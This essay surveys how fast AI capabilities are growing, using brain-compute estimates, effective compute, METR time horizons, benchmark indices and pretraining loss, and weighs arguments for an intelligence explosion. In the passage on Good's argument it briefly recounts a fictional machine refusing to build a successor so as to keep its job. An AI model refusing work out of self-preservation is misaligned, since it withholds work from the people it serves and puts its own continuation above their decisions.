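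Moravec estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts how this figure grew. An early comparison of switching in brains and circuits gave 10¹². Scaling up from the retina by number of neurons gave 10¹³, the figure in *Mind Children*. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold.

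Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four methods of answering this question and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. The method Carlsmith trusts most estimates the computing needed to model the brain's signaling in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ electrical pulses cross the brain's connections each second, and if modeling each one takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Another method scales up from brain regions that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did, and the other two use the brain's energy supply and its communication capacity.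 Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹.

Much higher figures exist. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸. Some of these, including Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵, are for simulating a brain at a given level of biological detail. A machine that only has to do the same work as a brain may need far less computing power.

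The table compares these figures with supercomputers' scores on a standard 64-bit test and with AI chips' peak speeds at about 16-bit precision, which is enough for most AI work.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | First supercomputer to pass it | First single AI chip to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ | Early 2000s | 2016 (Nvidia P100) |
| Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | 2005 (Blue Gene/L) | 2017 (Nvidia V100) |
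| Signaling, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 2008 (Roadrunner) | About 2022 (Nvidia H100) |
| Connections times calculations | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2013 (Tianhe-2) | None of the main AI chips by the end of 2025 |
| Signaling, top of the plausible range | 10¹⁷ | 2018 (Summit) | None of the main AI chips by the end of 2025 |

The highest estimate for the brain is 10,000 times the lowest, yet supercomputers passed the two less than twenty years apart. Kurzweil argues that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter because growth is exponential. They matter more when growth is slower. An error of a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by ten doublings, which take ten years at his one-year doubling time and seventeen at the recent rate for AI chips.

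### Why human-level generality did not arrive on those dates

Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2020, more than every figure in the table, but nobody had a program that would have made it as capable as a person. Either the software was missing or the brain does more computing than these estimates allow. Fugaku's example isn't enough to determine which, but it shows that the arrival date of human-level AI can't be read directly from a hardware chart.

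Moravec had partly answered this objection in advance. He did not expect anyone to use a scarce $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so he thought AI would have to wait for cheap hardware, which he expected in the 2020s. AI researchers had worked with about 1 MIPS for decades, until around 1990. By the mid-1990s they had 100 MIPS, and robots began to drive long distances. Something similar may have happened with language models, which became broadly capable a few years after the price of a chip in Moravec's range fell to about $10,000. The timing fits well, although he expected robots rather than programs trained on text.

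The brain figures also cover only the computation needed to run a mind, not to produce one. Carlsmith describes an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. It might be fairer to compare training with everything a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ in twenty years. According to Epoch AI, training xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or some 800 times as many. Even if the brain runs at the top of Carlsmith's range, the model used more operations than the person. Yet it did not match an adult at everything, so an operation in training doesn't produce the same ability as an operation in a brain. People also start with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and nobody knows how many operations to add for that.

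### How fast effective compute is growing

Forecasters now track how much computing goes into training and how well developers use it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Chip performance per dollar grows only 1.49× a year. The rest comes mainly from higher spending, since the cost of training grows 3.5× a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. The fivefold growth therefore already includes better chips, so multiplying by chip improvements again would count them twice.

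The remaining factor is algorithmic efficiency, which is much harder to measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of about 3× a year for 2012 to 2023 and gives its own estimate of 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025. The newer estimate measures how fast the least training compute any developer has needed to reach a given level of capability is falling, including for levels that others reached first. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. Prices also suggest rapid gains. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by 5× to 10× a year, though this is the cost of running models rather than training them.

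Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of the 80% range) | 5× | 10× | 3.6 months |
| 3× (estimate for 2012 to 2023) | 5× | 15× | 3.1 months |
| 10× (best guess) | 5× | 50× | 2.1 months |
| 50× (high end of the 80% range) | 5× | 250× | 1.5 months |

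Multiplying growth in computing by growth in algorithmic efficiency treats the two as independent, and they probably aren't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, and much of the rest appeared only as training runs grew. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If training compute stopped growing, some of the measured efficiency gains would probably stop too. Epoch AI suspects that most of the improvement comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

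Growth of 15× to 50× a year in effective compute equals 1.2 to 1.7 tenfold increases a year. If each tenfold increase adds one equal step of ability, as in Moravec's robot vision examples, machines gain 1.2 to 1.7 steps every year. Their ability would grow exponentially only if the steps kept getting larger.

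## Are measured AI capabilities growing exponentially?

To check whether the steps of ability keep getting larger, we have to measure what models can do, not just what went into training them. METR measures the length of the tasks that models complete, Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one index, and AI companies track how well their models predict text. On the usual charts, task length grows exponentially and the index climbs along straight lines. OpenAI's prediction error barely moved for three years and then dropped steeply in 2026. These charts look very different, although they describe many of the same models.

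### How long a task can a model complete?

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering and AI research and works out how long each takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which the formula gives 50%. A five-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. The model may finish these tasks in minutes, and it may still be unable to do much of what a person does in an afternoon.

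In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test set from 170 tasks to 228 and found faster growth in recent years.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the earliest models) | 3.6× |
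| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

Leaving older models out of the fit shortens the doubling time with either set of tasks, so growth has probably sped up. The current measured rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. For mostly the same models, the doubling time was 165 days with the old set and 131 days with the new one, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR considers the new set better but had no strict rule for selecting tasks, so a different reasonable set could give a different rate.

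METR is also running out of tasks that models fail. It needs failures to locate the point where success drops to 50%, and these now come mostly from very long tasks, which are expensive to test on people. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would take nearly 16 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

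METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that takes judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. However, they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline acceptable at the task, while models from a year earlier had fallen clearly short. Such ratings show improvement but can't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish.

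Even for coding, passing an automatic check is easier than producing work that people want. METR's *Notes* page summarizes a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written bug fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. If maintainers rejected half the solutions at every task length, the horizon would be shorter but could still double just as often. If they rejected a growing share as tasks got longer, the horizon for usable work would grow more slowly than METR's doubling time implies.

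### One improvement, three curves

Suppose a company's models start with a one-hour horizon that doubles every four months. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\beta = 1$, so the chance of success on an eight-hour task is $h/(h+8)$.

| Month | Time horizon | Doublings so far | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 11% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 | 20% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 | 33% |
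| 12 | 8 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4 | 67% |
| 20 | 32 hours | 5 | 80% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 6 | 89% |

For the same models, the time horizon in hours grows exponentially, the number of doublings rises linearly, and the success rate follows an S-curve that flattens after the first year. An observer might therefore report runaway progress or a slowdown, depending on whether they look only at the hours or only at the success rate.

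The hours have a real zero, but that doesn't make them the true measure of ability. If ability were proportional to hours, the step from Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computer program to Opus 4.5. Anthropic released the two models two and a half months apart, and few people would describe the difference between them that way.

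Measuring AI capability in hours may exaggerate its growth because the time people need rises steeply with difficulty. A student might spend weeks on a problem that a specialist solves in an afternoon, but we wouldn't call the specialist fifty times as intelligent. If each step in difficulty multiplies the time people need by the same factor, a model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing time horizon. Counting doublings avoids this problem, but it oddly treats going from one second to two as the same amount of progress as going from one week to two.

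The best argument for measuring AI capabilities in hours of human work is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a task that takes a person twice as long is usually worth about twice as much. If the time horizon grows exponentially, the models' usefulness might too, at least on tasks like METR's and provided their work is good enough to use.

"Exponential" can describe the growth of a particular quantity with a true zero, such as the length of software task that the best models complete half the time. That length has grown at least exponentially since 2019. But nobody has shown that intelligence is proportional to task length, so we can't conclude that intelligence has grown exponentially too. For the same reason, a straight line on another scale doesn't show that intelligence is growing only linearly.

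A sudden change of pace is better evidence about AI progress than an exponential shape, as long as the scale itself has no break at the same point. If the horizon in the example began doubling every two months from month 12, the hours, the doublings and the success rate would all start rising twice as fast at that moment. Smoothly rescaling the measure can bend a straight line into a curve, but it preserves a sudden change of pace.

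### Did the benchmark trend break in 2024?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks, few of which cover every model. Epoch AI assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores together. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still get comparable scores if other models link their benchmarks.

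This is the same kind of curve as METR's, with $C_m$ in place of the logarithm of the time horizon. The ECI therefore measures something like the number of doublings, which helps explain why it rises in straight lines while a chart of hours curves steeply upward. Its zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, but it could have assigned them 0 and 20. So it is no more meaningful to say that the ECI doubled than to say that an IQ doubled, though the ECI can still show that progress sped up.

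Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. The researchers tried eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. They fitted each curve to the data up to some point, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

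Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up. Two straight lines predicted these measures best, one for reasoning models such as o1 and o3 and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, this means the doubling time fell to between a third and a half of its earlier length.

Epoch AI's test gives good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but little evidence about whether it is still speeding up. Two straight lines, which represent a pace that changed once and then held steady, predicted well, but so did several curves that keep bending upward. Epoch AI therefore couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

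The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no tools, which may keep them from making much use of newer skills that companies trained in other settings. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. Epoch AI adds that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. Companies can therefore train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

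Part of the break could also come from how the scales are built. Many hard benchmarks for mathematics and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models, and they test what those models do well. The time horizon has a similar weakness, because METR combined a set of very short tasks with sets of longer ones that test models differently. If both scales exaggerate progress at the point where reasoning starts to matter, their agreement is weaker evidence of a break than it seems. Still, o1 and o3 could solve problems that earlier models could not, so it would go too far to doubt that anything changed.

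The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the 2024 speed-up in the overall trend came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's ECI scores showed no break that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people credit the later break to coding agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests it may instead be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later. If so, each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, and the overall trend will speed up again only if someone finds another method as good.

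### How well can models predict text?

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text before that later stage:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The loss is 1.39 if the model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, and 0.69 if it always gives one half. Perplexity is $e^L$, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

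In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers this number central to understanding AI progress. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and he thinks other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. In November 2026 he published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news's *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

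Most of the improvement came within a few months. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten.

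The faster rate can't last, because at 0.156 a year a loss of 0.732 would reach zero in less than five years, and no model can predict with certainty everything a programmer will type. Nobody knows how low the loss can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself lists this unknown minimum among the problems with the measure.

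There is also no reliable way to convert loss into ability. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI said that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76 and that further transformative abilities should follow at 0.68 to 0.70. However, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, in a comment reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). It is also very uncertain when OpenAI will reach that range. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about eleven weeks at the recent rate and about a year and a half at the old one.

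### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

AI may have sped up the research, since coding agents had become much more useful by early 2026. But the timing alone is weak evidence, because many other things changed at OpenAI in the same months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI sped up research at Anthropic, a rival company.

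The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply all the ideas its human researchers had built up, using computing power that its earlier pretraining had left unused. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default hypothesis.

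The long-run average supports this view. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the unreleased model of November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.18, or 0.05 a year. That is slower than the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was 0.08 in about a year. The 2026 drop looks extraordinary partly because it followed a flat stretch, and AI help with research in 2026 can't explain why the loss was flat before then. The backlog and AI help could both have contributed to the drop. If the backlog was the main cause, the fall should slow as OpenAI uses it up, but if AI is now generating the improvements, the fall could continue until the loss nears its floor.

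Some of the break may come from the measurement. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample is small. The blog's author doubts that this explains the drop. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some progress and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it couldn't produce a drop two years later. A model trained on more code in OpenAI's style might also do better on this sample without predicting other text any better.

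Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released the same kind of data for his company on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic measures loss on different text, so its values aren't comparable with OpenAI's, but a quirk of OpenAI's code sample shouldn't affect Anthropic's curve. These are the average rates implied by the values 机器之心 lists.

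| Anthropic models | Period | Fall in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2023 to June 2024 | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | None | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | February 2025 to April 2026 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 | April to autumn 2026 | 0.013 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
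| Unreleased models | August to November 2026 | 0.013 | 0.05 |

The loss fell at roughly the same pace between these released models in 2026 as in 2023 and early 2024. It fell faster among the unreleased ones, but that rate comes from three models over three months. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, though less distinctly than at OpenAI. METR thinks this difference may partly be because Anthropic's loss kept declining before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. That fits a backlog at OpenAI better than a sevenfold speed-up across the industry.

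Anthropic has improved its models without relying on ever larger training runs. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed so much that a model's loss is now a far better guide to its ability than the compute used in a single training run. Compute still matters for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning.

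### Why benchmark scores didn't jump as well

If the ECI were just a smooth rescaling of loss, a sevenfold break in OpenAI's loss should have produced a similar break in its ECI scores. According to Techkoll, METR found no such break in early 2026, either in the ECI or in METR's own combined score, the METR Capability Index. Loss must therefore leave out something that these scores measure, and the figures that 机器之心 reproduces from Anthropic's version of the ECI show how much it can leave out.

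| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

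From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed, because OpenAI made the gains through reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Developers could deliberately make loss an even worse measure of ability. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

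In a December 5 note, which Techkoll summarizes, three METR researchers suggested an explanation for the missing break. Models differ in how well they predict text and how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. Models can write a lot before answering on the ECI and METR's index, so their scores reflect both abilities. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly at using extra output in 2024 and 2025 and mainly at prediction in 2026, keeping the combined scores on a steady trend. METR published this as a hypothesis, with less review than its research reports get. It fits the table well and implies that ECI scores can keep rising in a straight line even when the source of progress changes.

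Better prediction and better use of output may each contribute about half of the current pace. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models that predicted text equally well, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the overall trend for the best open models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, benchmark progress would continue at roughly half speed even if pretraining stopped improving.

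## Why would one gain in machine intelligence lead to the next?

Until recently, people supplied nearly all the ideas behind AI progress. Many of those who expect much faster growth think that machines will take over this research, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. Good gave the original argument for this in 1965, in a couple of sentences. With the assumptions he left unstated, it runs as follows:

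1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing intelligent machines is one of those activities.
3. So the machine can design a better machine than people can, and therefore a better one than itself.
4. The machine, or someone using it, builds that better machine.
5. The new machine is a better designer still, and the gains keep coming.
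6. So machines leave human intelligence far behind.

The inference in step 3 from "better than people can" to "better than itself" is mostly sound. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on it, unless people had already found the best possible design. Good also considered whether the machine would be willing to do this. In one science-fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that even this machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

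Step 5 needs much more support than Good gave it. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and guessed that a machine of ordinary human ability could probably be made ultraintelligent for twice the cost. But even a machine that designs better than its makers could find only a few more improvements worth making.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's argument into a stricter one with three premises. The first is that human-level AI will arrive within centuries. The second is that, within decades of that, AI will be more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that, within further decades, AI will be as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Possible obstacles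 include a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

Going from human-level AI to something more intelligent requires a method that developers can extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a human brain into a computer has the same drawback, since a more accurate copy isn't more intelligent. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

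The last premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even an endless series of such gains would add up to only about 21%. If every generation gained 10%, 49 generations would multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

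Whether the gains shrink also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restates the argument in terms of any ability that helps to create more of itself, instead of intelligence. Programming might be one, if better programmers can write programs that program better still. This version also avoids a difficulty described in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless we can rank all intelligences along a single line. But it also has to assume that abilities we care about, such as doing science, improve along with programming.

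Chalmers offers little evidence for proportionality. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns stay high over many generations. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the computers he designed couldn't design anything.

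Thorstad's reply defeats the example, but the thesis could still be true. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers calls proportionality "the key issue" and regrets that none of the 26 commentaries on his earlier paper focused on it. He also repeats a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. If we could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training teachers, there should be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, partly because being 10% better at teaching doesn't make your pupils 10% better at it, and partly because human brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Anyone who believes in the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI is different. The best answer is probably that a designer can change the machine's "brain", while a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have.

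### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book puts the same question in a form that allows for increasing difficulty. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives his equation:

$$\text{Rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{Optimization power}}{\text{Recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into making a machine more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort the next unit of intelligence takes. If a machine does the research that improves it, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

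Bostrom derives hyperbolic growth by assuming that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. With his numbers, according to Thorstad, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom justifies the assumption by supposing that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last, so if effort stayed constant, each unit of capacity would be getting easier to add.

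Thorstad answers that effort was not constant, since the chip industry needed about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep Moore's law going. He adds that machines did not become twice as intelligent whenever their transistors doubled. Both points are right, and they suggest that recalcitrance was rising.

Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Once someone had copied a brain into software, engineers could quickly simplify and speed up the copy. A machine could also read a huge library or move to bigger computers. Thorstad finds such gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue all the way to superintelligence. A reader who commented under the same reading guide similarly objected that spare hardware and unread text are one-off gains that developers have probably used up already. This objection is stronger for text now than in 2014, because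 developers have since trained language models on much of the public internet.

Bostrom also suggests that a single missing insight might produce superintelligence, or that a system might reach a crossover point, where its general reasoning becomes good enough to take over its own improvement. Thorstad dismisses both as restatements of the hope behind the theory. This seems too harsh on the crossover point, which describes a specific change in who does the research. But reaching it would only increase optimization power, and the pace of improvement would still depend on how hard the remaining improvements were.

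### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much a machine's ability grows when it uses that ability to improve itself. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, splitting one uranium atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one in the next round, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

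The doubling took as long as two minutes only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If each neutron had led to an average of 1.0006 new ones through prompt neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the return on each round determines whether growth continues, and the time each round takes determines how fast it goes. An AI that can improve by rewriting its software could complete a round much sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to raise these two questions about minds, not to claim that they behave like uranium.

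He describes three possible answers. If every further step in ability takes exponentially more computing, self-improvement soon stalls. If AI behaves like the world economy, which reinvests its output and has grown roughly exponentially for decades, progress speeds up gradually as machines do more of the work. In the third case, the returns are high enough to cause an intelligence explosion. His main evidence for this case is human evolution.

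Human ancestors became far more capable without exponentially more natural selection. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from the more apelike *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about three times as large as a great ape's and is built from mostly the same parts, yet humans have developed science and spacecraft. They made all their later progress without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. Yudkowsky expects an AI that can make all three kinds of change to itself to improve much faster than human civilization has.

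The evolution of larger human brains provides a second argument, which Yudkowsky summarizes in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). A larger brain uses more energy, so natural selection should enlarge it only as long as the benefit of extra brain tissue justifies the extra energy. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for a few million years. Yudkowsky infers that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because improvements in how the brain worked let it use added neurons better. However, brains would also have grown if the energy they needed had become easier to get, for example through cooking.

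Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an influential reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution was selecting chimpanzees' ancestors for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees do, not for science or technology. It could therefore have left simple changes untried that would have made them much better at both. When some of those changes happened to become useful for survival, technological ability rose sharply. AI developers, in contrast, deliberately work on the abilities they want, so they are less likely to overlook a simple change that produces a huge jump. Christiano expects AI to improve very fast, but he thinks somewhat weaker systems will transform the world before the most powerful ones arrive.

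His reply weakens the case for a sudden jump, but leaves open whether improvements compound. The reply is stronger now than in 2018, because companies train models directly on programming and research tasks. The ape experiments by Herrmann and colleagues raise another doubt about the evolutionary evidence. If small children differ from chimpanzees mainly in social learning, much of the human advantage may come from crossing a single threshold, after which knowledge could accumulate from one generation to the next. An enormous gain from crossing that threshold would not imply that there is another one above it.

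### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is hundreds or thousands of times ours. He doesn't deny that AI might reach human level or speed up its own improvement for a time.

Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, because fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model from 1960 it became infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason not to assume that growth will continue indefinitely, but it is less useful for predicting where growth will stop. Machine intelligence could still level off far above human level.

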